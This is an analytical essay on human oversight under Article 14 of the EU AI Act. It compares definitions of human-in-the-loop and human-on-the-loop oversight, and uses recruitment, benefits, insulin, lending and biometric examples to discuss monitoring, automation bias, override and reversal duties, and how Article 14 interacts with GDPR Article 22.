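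For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop, even if the volume of actions is high. It describes human-on-the-loop as "not particularly recommended" for these systems because their effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. Under either model, someone must be able to deactivate the system immediately. The system must also record both the action it proposed or carried out and the responsible person's final action. An employer could use these records to see how often its recruiter disagrees with the software.

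In one of two invented examples, an AI system proposes the next insulin dose for patients with a chronic disease. A doctor validates or adjusts the dose using blood values the system has collected, before the patient fills the pump with that amount and administers it. AESIA requires human-in-the-loop oversight here because a wrong dose could harm the patient as soon as it takes effect.

In the other example, a system analyses families' applications for public aid and proposes an amount for each. A public official can review the applications one by one and must validate the amount based on the family's economic and social situation. AESIA chooses human-in-the-loop mainly because of the decision's impact on the family, but also because the system only makes proposals and nothing has to happen immediately.

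The aid example is convincing because a family can usually wait a day for a correct decision. The insulin example works only because the patient fills the pump by hand after the doctor has replied. A pump that adjusted its own dose every few minutes couldn't wait for a doctor each time, and the delay could harm the patient. AESIA admits that people often can't intervene in every action when volumes are high, but section 4.2.5 describes no option between approving an action beforehand and reversing it afterwards.

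AESIA's reason also doesn't fully support its advice. If some effects are hard to reverse, a person should be able to act before they occur. Mandatory approval allows this, but so does a veto period long enough to use. The argument counts against oversight that begins only after the effect, which is how the guide defines human-on-the-loop, but not against the synchronous mode that Baum and Laux describe under the same name.

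### Four test cases

Four arrangements show how far the three accounts agree. In the first, recruitment software proposes rejections, and none goes out until a recruiter has confirmed it. In the second, a benefits office's software releases a payment after 30 seconds unless an official blocks it. In the third, the same office's software decides several hundred applications overnight, and the decisions go out only after an official has reviewed the batch. In the fourth, that software sends some refusals immediately, and an official can reverse them within a week.

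| Case | 2019 guidelines | Baum and Laux | AESIA, section 4.2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off | In-the-loop | In-the-loop | In-the-loop, ex ante |
| Payment after 30 seconds unless blocked | In-the-loop, if the ability to intervene is enough | On-the-loop, synchronous | No clear fit |
| Nightly batch, released only after review | In-the-loop, if the official can intervene in each decision | In-the-loop by their definition, on-the-loop by their own example | In-the-loop, if the official validates each decision |
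| Immediate refusal, reversible for a week | Override belongs to in-command; on-the-loop needs monitoring and a say in design | On-the-loop, but in none of the three modes | On-the-loop, ex post; advised against for high-risk systems |

Mandatory sign-off counts as human-in-the-loop under all three accounts, so a provider can safely call it that. Each of the other cases shows a different weakness in the definitions.

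#### The 30-second payment

If an official can intervene in every payment but doesn't have to, the system counts as human-in-the-loop under the literal wording of the 2019 guidelines, but not under the Commission's restatement, which requires her to act on each payment. Baum and Laux would classify her as a switch because payments go out without any action from her.

AESIA's definitions pair oversight before the effect with partial automation, and oversight after the effect with full automation. In this case, the automation is full but the oversight comes before the effect, so a company following the guide could argue for either label. The agency recommends only one of them for high-risk systems.

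None of the accounts specifies how long a veto period must be. If an official has 30 seconds to veto each payment but fifty arrive every minute, she can spend little more than one second on each. She still counts as on the loop, because the definition requires only that intervention be possible.

#### The nightly batch

Baum and Laux discuss a nearly identical case, in which decisions are "released only after batch review". They call this synchronous with latency, which makes it a form of human-on-the-loop. But they hold that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, even if it has become routine. If nothing leaves the office until the official has released the batch, her release looks like a mandatory sign-off.

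Their label is hard to defend because their definition is about *effective* outputs, a word they included to cover sign-offs. A refusal that sits in a queue has no effect on the applicant, so the official who changes it is not correcting an effective output, even though the software has already made every decision and she may change only a few.

Which model applies depends on what happens to the batch if the official is ill. If it waits for her, the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. If it goes out at eight in the morning whether or not she has looked at it, the arrangement is human-on-the-loop, and she has a few hours to intervene. The decisions in the test case go out only after review, so it is human-in-the-loop. Neither arrangement is asynchronous supervision, because she can still change every decision before it reaches anyone.

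She can control the release of the batch without examining each decision. She could open ten files, find no mistakes and release several hundred decisions with one click. That would satisfy the causal definition of human-in-the-loop but not AESIA's, which requires a person to intervene in every action. In the agency's aid example, the official validates an amount for each family.

#### The reversible refusal

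Here the software acts first and the official can correct it later. AESIA calls this human-on-the-loop, and it also fits the lending example in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The 2019 guidelines instead place the power to override under human-in-command.

The official fits Baum and Laux's general definition of human-on-the-loop, since she can override the software's default output. But she doesn't fit any of their modes. In the synchronous mode she would act before the refusal took effect, and in the asynchronous mode she would change how the system treats future applicants. Instead, she corrects one past decision. The omission is awkward because this arrangement is common and the Commission's 2020 White Paper had already listed it separately.

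We could close the gap by treating the refusal as taking effect only when the week is over, which would make the oversight synchronous. This is reasonable for some decisions. If an office orders a family to repay money but doesn't collect it for a week, an official who cancels the order on day three prevents most of the harm. It is less reasonable when reversing the decision can't undo what happened in the meantime. A family refused benefits may have to pay its rent on day two, and a rejected job applicant may have accepted a worse job by the time the recruiter changes her mind.

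### What an exact description must answer

The four cases are easy to tell apart without the disputed names. Three questions are enough:

1. Is the person necessary? If she does nothing, either the output never takes effect or it takes effect anyway. The answer must state whether it applies to each output or only to a batch.
2. Can she act before the output takes effect? If so, how long does she have? The EDPS considers this window the stage at which oversight can matter most.
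3. What can she change? It may be the individual output, the system's future behaviour, or whether the system runs at all.

The cases come out as follows:

| Case | Is the person necessary? | Can she act before the effect? | What can she change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off | Yes, for each rejection | Yes, without a time limit | The individual rejection |
| Payment after 30 seconds unless blocked | No | Yes, for 30 seconds | The individual payment |
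| Nightly batch, released only after review | Yes, for the batch | Yes, until she releases it | Any decision in the batch |
| Immediate refusal, reversible for a week | No | No | The individual refusal, afterwards |

The question of what the overseer can change is the easiest to neglect, because two people looking at the same screen can have quite different powers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of how a system behaves over many cases. For example, a radiologist and a system designer each lack the tools to do the other's job. The radiologist can correct an AI-generated report, which helps the patient in front of her. The designer, on noticing that the reports are getting worse over time, can have the system retrained, which helps later patients.

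Human-in-command oversight mainly requires authority over the system as a whole, not just over its individual decisions. For example, a recruiter who can reverse every rejection made by hiring software may still be unable to withdraw the software from use.

A provider could answer all three questions in a few lines of its instructions for use. For example, it could state that the software sends each rejection 24 hours after making it, whether or not a recruiter has looked at it, and that the recruiter can change or cancel the rejection during that time. It could add that she can stop the software at any moment, but that only the provider can alter the ranking criteria. An employer, or an authority checking the product, could test each of these statements.

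## The duties to monitor, to interpret outputs and to verify identifications

Article 14 specifies only indirectly whether a person is necessary, when she can act and what she can change. Items (a) to (c) of paragraph 4 cover what an overseer must be able to see and understand, but do not make her approval a condition for anything. Paragraph 5 does make human approval a condition for acting on a remote biometric identification.

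### Monitoring a running system

Item (a) combines understanding the system with monitoring it. The purpose, according to the European Commission's consolidated text, is "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Understanding has to come first, because a recruiter can't recognise unexpected performance unless she knows what to expect.

The wording of the duty to monitor fits a person on the loop. Suppose recruitment software normally rejects about 80% of applicants. After an update, it loses the work history in any CV laid out in two columns, and the rejection rate rises to 95%. A recruiter who confirms rejections one at a time finds each one reasonable, because the candidate appears to have no experience. A colleague who follows the rejection rate notices the jump on the first day. An employer whose recruiter approves every rejection therefore still needs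 someone to watch for patterns across decisions, though the same recruiter could do both.

Item (a) doesn't require the overseer to detect a fault before any output takes effect. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the risks, so a weekly look at the logs might be enough for software that only suggests which applications to read first. It wouldn't be enough for an automatic insulin pump, because a week of wrong doses could kill the patient.

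"Addressing" means more than watching. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who can only observe, or whose stop button doesn't work, fails the first condition. But the necessary power varies. For a tool that assesses university applications and advises an admissions committee, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard or overwrite the output and report problems to the provider.

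Monitoring without the power to intervene could satisfy item (a) only where the overseer can quickly reach someone who has that power. Item (a) requires that she be able to monitor *with a view to* addressing anomalies, so a provider could argue that someone else, such as an engineer at the software company, may fix them. This argument has some force, because a recruiter can't repair a program that misreads CVs. But Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, and a report that the provider reads two weeks later doesn't help the people who apply in the meantime.

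### Staying aware of automation bias

The duty in item (b), to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, applies "in particular" to systems that advise human decision-makers. The typical overseer in this case is therefore in the loop, such as a recruiter who decides whether to confirm a proposed rejection.

The phrase "in particular" doesn't exclude the other models of oversight, though. Someone who supervises a self-running system also relies on it each time she lets an output pass, and her over-reliance is harder to spot because it consists of doing nothing. The word "remain" also suggests awareness throughout the period of use, so a brief mention in induction training years earlier would probably not be enough.

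According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the provision on automation bias seems to be the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why the Act names this bias and no other. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, for example, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. One possible explanation they offer is that lawmakers would rather accept some human error than let decision-making power shift to machines.

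#### What a provider has to do

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law requires providers to do more than warn of automation bias in the instructions for use. They see a considerable risk that providers will stop at such a warning, which would be the easiest response. Because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, a provider has to find out whether its warnings actually make people aware of the bias. And because the point of awareness is to reduce over-reliance, the provider's measures should make over-reliance less likely.

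The first step of this argument is convincing, but the second goes beyond the wording of item (b). A recruiter can know about automation bias and still be too tired to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves criticise the Act for confining itself to measures that raise awareness. A duty to reduce over-reliance follows more easily from paragraph 1, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. Under either paragraph, a careful provider would test its interface on the kind of people who will use it.

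Laux and Ruschemeier take ideas for what to build from efforts in US courts to reduce racial and gender bias. These include slowing decisions down, simplifying tasks, reminding decision-makers that they can err, and keeping records that reveal patterns across many decisions. Recruitment software could, for example, show the CV before the ranking, or pause after fifty confirmations in a row. It is uncertain how well such methods would work against automation bias, because psychologists understand it mainly as a problem of attention rather than prejudice.

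Recruiters may also start to discard good results if the software keeps warning them that its results could be wrong. The provider has an incentive to warn too often, since Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, while the harm from wrong corrections falls on the employer and the applicants.

#### What the deployer has to do

Item (b) addresses the provider, but automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must handle in a day, what training she gets and whether anyone holds her accountable for the results, all of which can affect the bias.

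Article 26(2), on the competence and training of overseers, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible to read it together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias as far as deployers control its causes. This reading fits the way the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Otherwise an employer could give a recruiter 1,900 rejections to confirm in an afternoon, and only the software company would be responsible for making her aware of the bias.

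Baum and Laux also argue that being in the loop makes it harder to look at a process critically, because someone whose action the process needs in order to run is part of it. They suggest that a second person, who doesn't handle individual cases, review the overall pattern. Where an employer can't arrange this, the software could show the recruiter when her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

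#### Proving a breach

Awareness is a state of mind, so an authority can't inspect it as it would inspect a stop button. The authority could treat over-reliance as evidence that the provider or the deployer failed, but a single decision rarely proves over-reliance. A recruiter who confirms one bad rejection may have agreed with it. Psychologists establish a bias through experiments with many data points, and repeating a company's oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much.

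Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses who review the working conditions and the records. Time stamps would be useful for this. If the log shows 1,900 confirmations in four hours, the recruiter spent an average of less than eight seconds on each. An expert could conclude that she can't have read the CVs, without knowing which rejections were wrong. That matters because hiring often has no agreed correct result to measure her decisions against.

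The duty in item (b) also doesn't apply to systems that Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk status. These include certain systems that compare earlier human decisions with usual patterns and aren't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider itself assesses, before the sale, whether its system is exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system even if its provider intends it only as support. They propose that providers check the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

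### Interpreting single outputs and overall patterns

An overseer has to know what an output measures to interpret it correctly, as item (c) requires. Suppose the recruitment software gives an applicant a score of 62. This could mean that she ranks above 62% of the other applicants. It could also mean that, judging by past hiring decisions, recruiters would have invited someone like her in 62 cases out of 100. In that case, the score reflects past recruiters' preferences and may indicate very little about how well she would do the job. A recruiter who doesn't know which meaning applies can't use the score properly or recognise when it is wrong.

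Some errors can be detected only from aggregate indicators, such as a weekly chart of rejection rates, and not from a single rejection. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring system sets its own fairness threshold, requiring the selection rate of a minority group to be at least 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the result misses the threshold.

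But the indicator needs interpretation too. With ten people in each group, one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so the gap could easily be chance. The employer may look at the candidates and judge the selection fair. The provider's threshold does not bind the overseer either, because EU non-discrimination law has so far depended more on context than on a fixed statistical limit.

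Aggregate indicators mainly serve the monitoring duty in item (a). They can't usually replace the ability to read a single output, because item (c) refers to the system's "output", which under the Act includes individual predictions, recommendations and decisions. Item (d) also requires that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, which she can't do sensibly with aggregate indicators alone. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may justify relying only on indicators for a system that makes thousands of small adjustments a second, but it is hard to see how they could justify it for decisions about named people.

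The duty in item (c) is to make interpretation possible. This doesn't mean that someone must read every output, so the item is compatible with both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. A recruiter in the loop has to interpret a rejection before she confirms it, and can take as long as she needs. An official with 30 seconds to block a payment has to understand the output within that time, so the provider must make the display much simpler. If interpretation takes five minutes, she can't use her veto properly.

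Interpretation tools can also weaken the check they are meant to support. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, her idea of what a dangerous case looks like comes partly from the system's models. She can still override an alert, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of the system. A provider could counter this by also giving her the patient's original readings, without the system's assessment.

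### Two confirmations before acting on an identification

Unlike the first three items, paragraph 5 concerns biometric identification, which the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft amendment to data protection law, describes as a "one-to-many" search of a database. Paragraph 5 does not cover systems used solely for verification, a "one-to-one" comparison that only checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored template.

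If a football stadium lawfully uses cameras to find banned fans and the system matches a visitor with an entry on the list, the stewards may not turn him away until two qualified people have separately confirmed the match. A supervisor who only countersigns a colleague's conclusion has not verified the match. To limit the burden, Recital 73 allows the two people to belong to different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. It can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

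This is human-in-the-loop oversight in the strict sense, and the stadium can't act on the match unless two people confirm it. The wording is also stronger than in paragraph 4, which requires the provider to *enable* overseers to do certain things "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 omits that qualifier and requires the oversight measures to *ensure* that the deployer takes no action or decision without the two confirmations.

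The gates can stop a false match from harming an innocent visitor. But if the system fails to recognise a banned fan, it produces no identification for anyone to confirm. Someone who monitors the system's overall performance has to find those errors, so the duty in item (a) still applies alongside paragraph 5.

#### The exception for police and border authorities

The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law considers the two checks disproportionate. A police force can't use a staff shortage to exempt itself. Since national law can provide the exemption, police may need two confirmations for a match in one member state but not in another.

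The exception covers areas in which a false match can have especially serious consequences, such as arrest or deportation. The people affected still have some protection, because the rest of Article 14 applies and Articles 5(3) and 26(10) separately forbid the police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a remote biometric identification system. But this ban is weaker than a requirement for two separate confirmations, and it doesn't specify how many people must look at the match.

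### Whether one explicit gate rules out others

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that expressly makes human approval a condition for acting. A provider of recruitment software could therefore argue that no other type of high-risk system needs human approval before anyone acts on its output. The legislators evidently knew how to require approval, but they did so for only one type of system and introduced the requirement with the words "in addition". If paragraph 4 already required approval of every output, paragraph 5 would add only the need for a second person to approve.

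The argument refutes the view that Article 14 generally requires human-in-the-loop oversight. It also fits Baum and Laux's definition of human oversight as a form of human-on-the-loop. In their view, an overseer as such isn't a necessary link in the decision process, though the same person may also have a role inside it. Paragraph 5 is hard to reconcile with that definition because it makes two people necessary links, even though it is part of the Article on human oversight. However, the words "in addition" mean that the two confirmations can be read as a separate safeguard alongside oversight, which would be consistent with the definition.

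Proportionality under paragraph 3 may still make prior approval necessary for other systems, such as the one in AESIA's guide that proposes insulin doses. If a doctor couldn't reliably catch a dosing mistake within a veto period, only prior approval would reduce the risk enough. Paragraph 5 then means that the legislators made this assessment themselves for remote biometric identification, while providers have to make it case by case for other systems.

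A veto period in recruitment software might protect applicants as well as mandatory approval does if the software holds every rejection for a day and a recruiter has time to read them, but ten minutes would be too short for 1,900 rejections. A provider that chooses a veto period should therefore be able to explain why it is long enough.

### When data protection law requires a person in the decision

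Even where Article 14 doesn't require human approval before a decision takes effect, another law may. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with adequate safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

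Article 22 requires a person to take part in the decision before it takes effect, unless an exception applies. Under the contract or consent exception, the organisation may let the software decide, but it needs someone who can review the case afterwards on request.

Baum and Laux point out that Article 22, on its face, depends on whether a person was present in the decision chain, so an employee who clicks "approve" without reading would seem to satisfy it. They think well-prepared on-the-loop oversight under Article 14 can protect people better than such an approval.

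The Court of Justice has made a human rubber stamp much less useful as a way around the rules on automated decisions. Its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency whose scores help lenders judge whether people will repay. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision, although the agency could argue that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the test is whether the final decision rests decisively on the score, and that this can be so even if someone at the bank has the formal and actual power to decide differently.

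The judgment therefore covers the whole process of granting a loan, whereas Article 14 concerns the system's design. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, arguing that a decision may still be automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer do everything that Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) require. Their view is the better one after *SCHUFA*, because a loan officer can be fully aware of automation bias and able to overrule the software, yet follow its score in practically every case. It remains unclear how much human involvement is enough, and it is very difficult to prove from outside that a person really decided.

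### One loan application under both laws

A woman asks her bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank uses another company's AI software, which estimates a 12% risk that she won't repay. The bank's limit is 10%, so the software recommends refusal. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation responsible for the use of her data.

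Article 14(4) determines what the loan officer must be able to do. Under item (a), she should be able to learn that, say, the software is less accurate for people who have recently become self-employed, and to notice if refusals suddenly rise. Under item (b), she should be aware that she may be inclined to accept the recommendation without examining it. Under item (c), she should understand that 12% is an estimate for a group, meaning that about 88 of 100 similar applicants would repay. These items do not determine whether she must approve the refusal before it goes out.

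Three ways of organising the work lead to different results:

| Arrangement | Article 14 AI Act | Article 22 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The officer confirms each refusal but practically always follows the score | Applies; her approval alone doesn't prove effective oversight | Probably an automated decision, so the bank needs an exception |
| The software sends refusals, and the officer monitors it and can reverse them | Applies; acceptable only if her powers match the risk | An automated decision, so the bank needs an exception |
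| The officer assesses income and accounts herself and treats the score as one factor | Applies, because human involvement doesn't change the high-risk status | Probably not a solely automated decision |

Of the first two arrangements, only in the first does a refusal depend on the officer, but the outcome under Article 22 is probably the same for both. The third differs from the first in how much the score determines the result. The bank's organisation chart won't show that difference, but its records might, if they show how often the officer departs from the recommendation and why.

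The two laws don't always apply together. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's own scoring system probably isn't an "AI system" under the Act. If so, Article 22 would cover it but Article 14 wouldn't. Article 14 also won't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, while Article 22 already binds the bank.

Article 22 may change before then. The Commission has proposed amending it in the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's dates. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that it welcomed an early Council text because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April on a later interim draft, confirms that the draft kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. But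 a recital in that draft would make the contract exception easier to use, because an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The woman who was refused a loan can argue today that the bank did not need to automate the decision, because a loan officer could have made it. With that recital, her argument would be much weaker, though she could still demand that a person review the refusal. Article 22 applies unchanged for now. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks with Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027.

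## The duty to enable refusal, override and reversal

A loan officer can depart from a score only if the software allows it, and Article 14(4)(d) requires providers to make this possible. In the European Commission's consolidated text, overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output.

### Four verbs and four moments

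The Act doesn't define the verbs. In their ordinary meaning they follow one another in time:

- An overseer decides *not to use* the system before any output exists. A recruiter takes an application out of the pile and reads it herself, and the software never scores it.
- She *disregards* an output by deciding the case on other grounds. This presupposes an output that waits for a person.
- She *overrides* an output by changing or cancelling it before or as it takes effect.
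- She *reverses* an output by undoing it after it has taken effect.

The overseer's power not to use the system comes closest to human-in-command, but it applies to one situation at a time. A recruiter who may assess an unusual application without the software has this power, even if only the head of personnel can stop using the software altogether. She doesn't have it if the employer's database requires a score for every applicant.

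Software can also withhold its output automatically. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers. One question is whether the software withholds its output when its confidence is low or an applicant doesn't resemble the people it is meant for. This function is useful, but it can't replace the recruiter's power to refuse, because the software won't detect every case it handles badly.

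The line between overriding and reversing is less clear. Article 7 of the Act, on additions to the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, requires the Commission to consider whether a person can "override" a potentially harmful decision. The French version published by the Council of the European Union uses *annuler*, which means to cancel or annul, and all language versions of an EU law are equally authoritative. The French word suggests that an override need not replace the old output with a new one, so a recruiter who cancels a rejection doesn't have to invite the applicant. *Annuler* can also apply before or after a decision takes effect, so the verb alone doesn't settle the timing. A provider that advertises an "override" should therefore state whether it works before the rejection goes out, afterwards, or both.

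### Whether one ability is enough

The words "in any particular situation" point to individual cases. A recruiter who can only cancel a whole batch of 1,900 rejections can't decide about one applicant, and an engineer who changes next month's ranking criteria doesn't decide about any of this month's applicants.

The word "any" also suggests that providers should not limit overrides to exceptions they have defined in advance. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether overseers can go beyond such exceptions, for instance by adjusting rankings by hand. If recruitment software allowed overrides only for scores between 40 and 60, a recruiter could not correct the score of an applicant wrongly given a 5.

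The word "or" in item (d) is harder to interpret. A provider could read it as letting the provider choose just one of the three abilities: to disregard, override or reverse the output. Some commentary points in this direction, though it concerns oversight measures in general and not this "or". Sterz and colleagues argue that, because of the words "as appropriate and proportionate", not every high-risk system needs every measure in paragraph 4. Griesel and Matschak (2025), commenting on the provisional text in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, likewise make the choice of measure depend on what is proportionate in the individual case.

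The "or" could equally leave the choice to the overseer. A hotel that promises its guests tea or coffee breaks that promise if it has only tea. Similarly, item (d) requires that a person be able *to decide* to disregard, override or reverse the output, and a provider that supplies only one of these options takes that decision away from her. On this reading, the provider would have to make all three available.

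The grammar favours letting the overseer choose among the listed options, because the overseer is the one who must be able to "decide". Applied strictly, though, this reading would require functions that make no sense for some systems, since a tool that only advises a recruiter may produce nothing to reverse. Letting the provider choose which options to offer would be worse, because software that sent every rejection instantly could comply on the grounds that the recruiter remains free to disregard the rejections, even though applicants would already have received them.

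The most workable interpretation starts from the overseer's choice and uses the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to exclude abilities that, for the system in question, would add nothing or cost far too much. The provider then has to justify each omission. There is a practical reason to place this burden on the provider. As Griesel and Matschak point out, a provider that fails to select or build a measure directly restricts what the deployer can oversee. For example, an employer can train its recruiters but usually can't add a recall function to another company's software. Since Article 14 doesn't apply yet, no court has had to choose between these readings.

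### One application, handled in two ways

Punzi and colleagues describe a recruitment system with five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers it can compare, scores each applicant's fit, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. Suppose one of 2,000 applicants has eight years' experience as a project manager, but the software misreads her CV, finds no experience and ranks her 1,640th.

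#### The ranking as advice

If the ranking only advises the recruiter, she can correct the mistake in several ways. She can set the application aside before the software scores it, if the process lets her skip the scoring. After the software has produced the ranking, she can disregard it and invite the applicant anyway.

The recruiter can also override the ranking by moving the applicant up or, better, by correcting the misread CV and having the software score it again. Overriding matters once colleagues or other programs use the same list, where the applicant would otherwise still rank 1,640th. There is normally no output to reverse, because if the recruiter follows the ranking, rejects the applicant and later regrets it, she withdraws her own decision rather than the software's output.

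Recruiters can override the software's ranking of an applicant only if they can see that applicant. If the software shows only the top 50 of 2,000 applicants, it has in effect rejected the other 1,950 before a recruiter sees them. A provider that describes its shortlist as advice therefore has to let recruiters open and search the full list.

#### Automatic rejection

Now the employer switches on automatic sending, and everyone ranked below 100th receives a rejection. The recruiter can no longer disregard the output, because rejections go out without her approval. If she disagrees with one, she has to intervene to change the outcome.

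The person overseeing the software can refuse to use it for a particular application only if she can remove that application before it is scored. To override a rejection, she needs time between the software's decision and the email. The provider therefore has to build a queue that holds and displays pending rejections for a fixed period and lets her edit or cancel them. After a rejection has been sent, she can only reverse it.

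To reverse a rejection, the software must withdraw it and restore the application to the status it would have had, with its documents and original date of receipt. If the software deletes rejected applications immediately, the recruiter has nothing to restore. If it has passed the rejection on to other programs, it must correct their records too.

The employer also has to make sure that a reversal can still take effect. If it fills the last interview slot on Wednesday and the recruiter reverses the rejection on Thursday, there is no slot left for the applicant. The provider could address this in the instructions for use, for example by telling employers to keep a few slots free until the period for reversals has ended.

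| Ability | Ranking as advice | Automatic rejection | What the provider must build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | Available before scoring | Available before scoring | A route around the scoring |
| Disregarding | Available if the recruiter can see every applicant | Lost | For advice, access to the full list |
| Overriding | Available; important if others use the ranking | Available until the rejection goes out | An edit function; for automatic rejection, also a hold queue |
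| Reversing | Normally nothing to reverse | Available afterwards | Recall, stored files and restored status |

The recruiter must also find the mistaken rejections in time. Punzi and colleagues ask how the software alerts overseers to outputs that may need an override, and how its design lets them act promptly. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that selects outputs for review. In hiring, it could identify the applicants whom the software has obviously assessed fairly and leave the rest for a person to review.

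If such a tool selects 95 of the 1,900 rejections for review, a recruiter can spend five minutes on each in an eight-hour day, instead of about fifteen seconds on each of the 1,900. But a bad rejection that the tool doesn't select goes out without anyone having read it, so the provider has to test the selection as carefully as the ranking.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Item (d) concerns reversing the *output*, which may not undo its consequences. For example, a recruiter can withdraw a rejection a month later, when someone else already has the job. That would satisfy a literal reading of item (d). But under the opening words of paragraph 4, overseers need the listed abilities "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", and the aim of paragraph 2 is to reduce risk. A reversal that leaves all the harm in place does not serve that aim.

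Article 7 supports a strict view of reversibility. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take into account how easily people can correct or reverse the results. Under the Council of the European Union's text, results that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This rule concerns classification, and applying it directly to Article 14 would go too far, because hardly any high-risk system could then rely on reversal and the word "reverse" in item (d) would have almost no use. Still, it gives authorities a good reason not to accept a provider's bare assurance that staff can always correct mistakes later.

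An organisation may be unable to undo a missed deadline that someone else controls. Suppose the software wrongly rejects an applicant the day before an entrance test. If the employer runs the test, it can reverse the effect of the rejection by letting her take the test a week later. If a public examination board holds the test once a year, the employer can withdraw its rejection but can't give her another date.

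Disclosing an identity can never be undone. If the software sends a reference request to the current employer of an applicant who applied in confidence, her boss learns that she wants to leave. The Act's rules on live biometric identification by police in public places have the same limit. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, Article 5(3) requires them to stop immediately and delete the data and outputs. Deletion prevents further use of a match, but an officer who has read the name still knows it.

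A doctor also cannot take back a dose of insulin. She may be able to treat an overdose with sugar, but that is a new treatment rather than a reversal, and it may come too late if the patient is alone.

For disclosures and dangerous doses, the ability to reverse the output therefore can't satisfy item (d). The overseer needs either to approve the output before it takes effect or to have enough time to veto it. A self-adjusting insulin pump can't wait even for a veto, but the doctor can still decide not to use it for a particular patient, or set a lower maximum dose in advance. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm the pump could do within that limit.

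The problem is greater with AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. A recruitment agent might book interviews, send rejections and contact referees. Article 14(4) assumes a degree of control that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers difficult to establish for such systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) says that Article 14 requires the level of oversight to be chosen for each instance, and that no infrastructure then available for enforcing rules on running agents provided this.

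Reversibility would be a sensible basis for that choice. The agent could book interviews freely, because a recruiter can cancel them. It could hold each rejection for a day, and wait for approval before contacting a candidate's current employer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) connects items (d) and (e) with mechanisms that could support such a design, including tripwires and uncertainty thresholds that trigger a hand-off to a person. An uncertainty threshold alone would not be enough, because an agent can be confident and wrong about a step that nobody can undo.

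### A working button and the freedom to press it

Even if a provider builds every function in the table, the recruiter may still be unable to override a rejection in practice. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight that help identify why: causal power, access to information, self-control and fitting intentions. The overseer must know which action would reduce the risk, though her information needn't be perfect. If she is too exhausted to pay attention, she lacks self-control.

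Sterz and colleagues connect items (d) and (e) mainly with causal power and self-control. To use that power well, an overseer also needs the information that items (a) and (c) are meant to secure.

An overseer can lack causal power even when the override button works. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, for example in a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. Suppose the software holds each rejection for 24 hours, but the employer requires a manager's signature for every override and the manager takes three days to sign. Every rejection then goes out before the overseer can stop it. Although the software company has supplied the technical ability to override, the employer has withheld the authority that Article 26(2) requires it to give the overseer.

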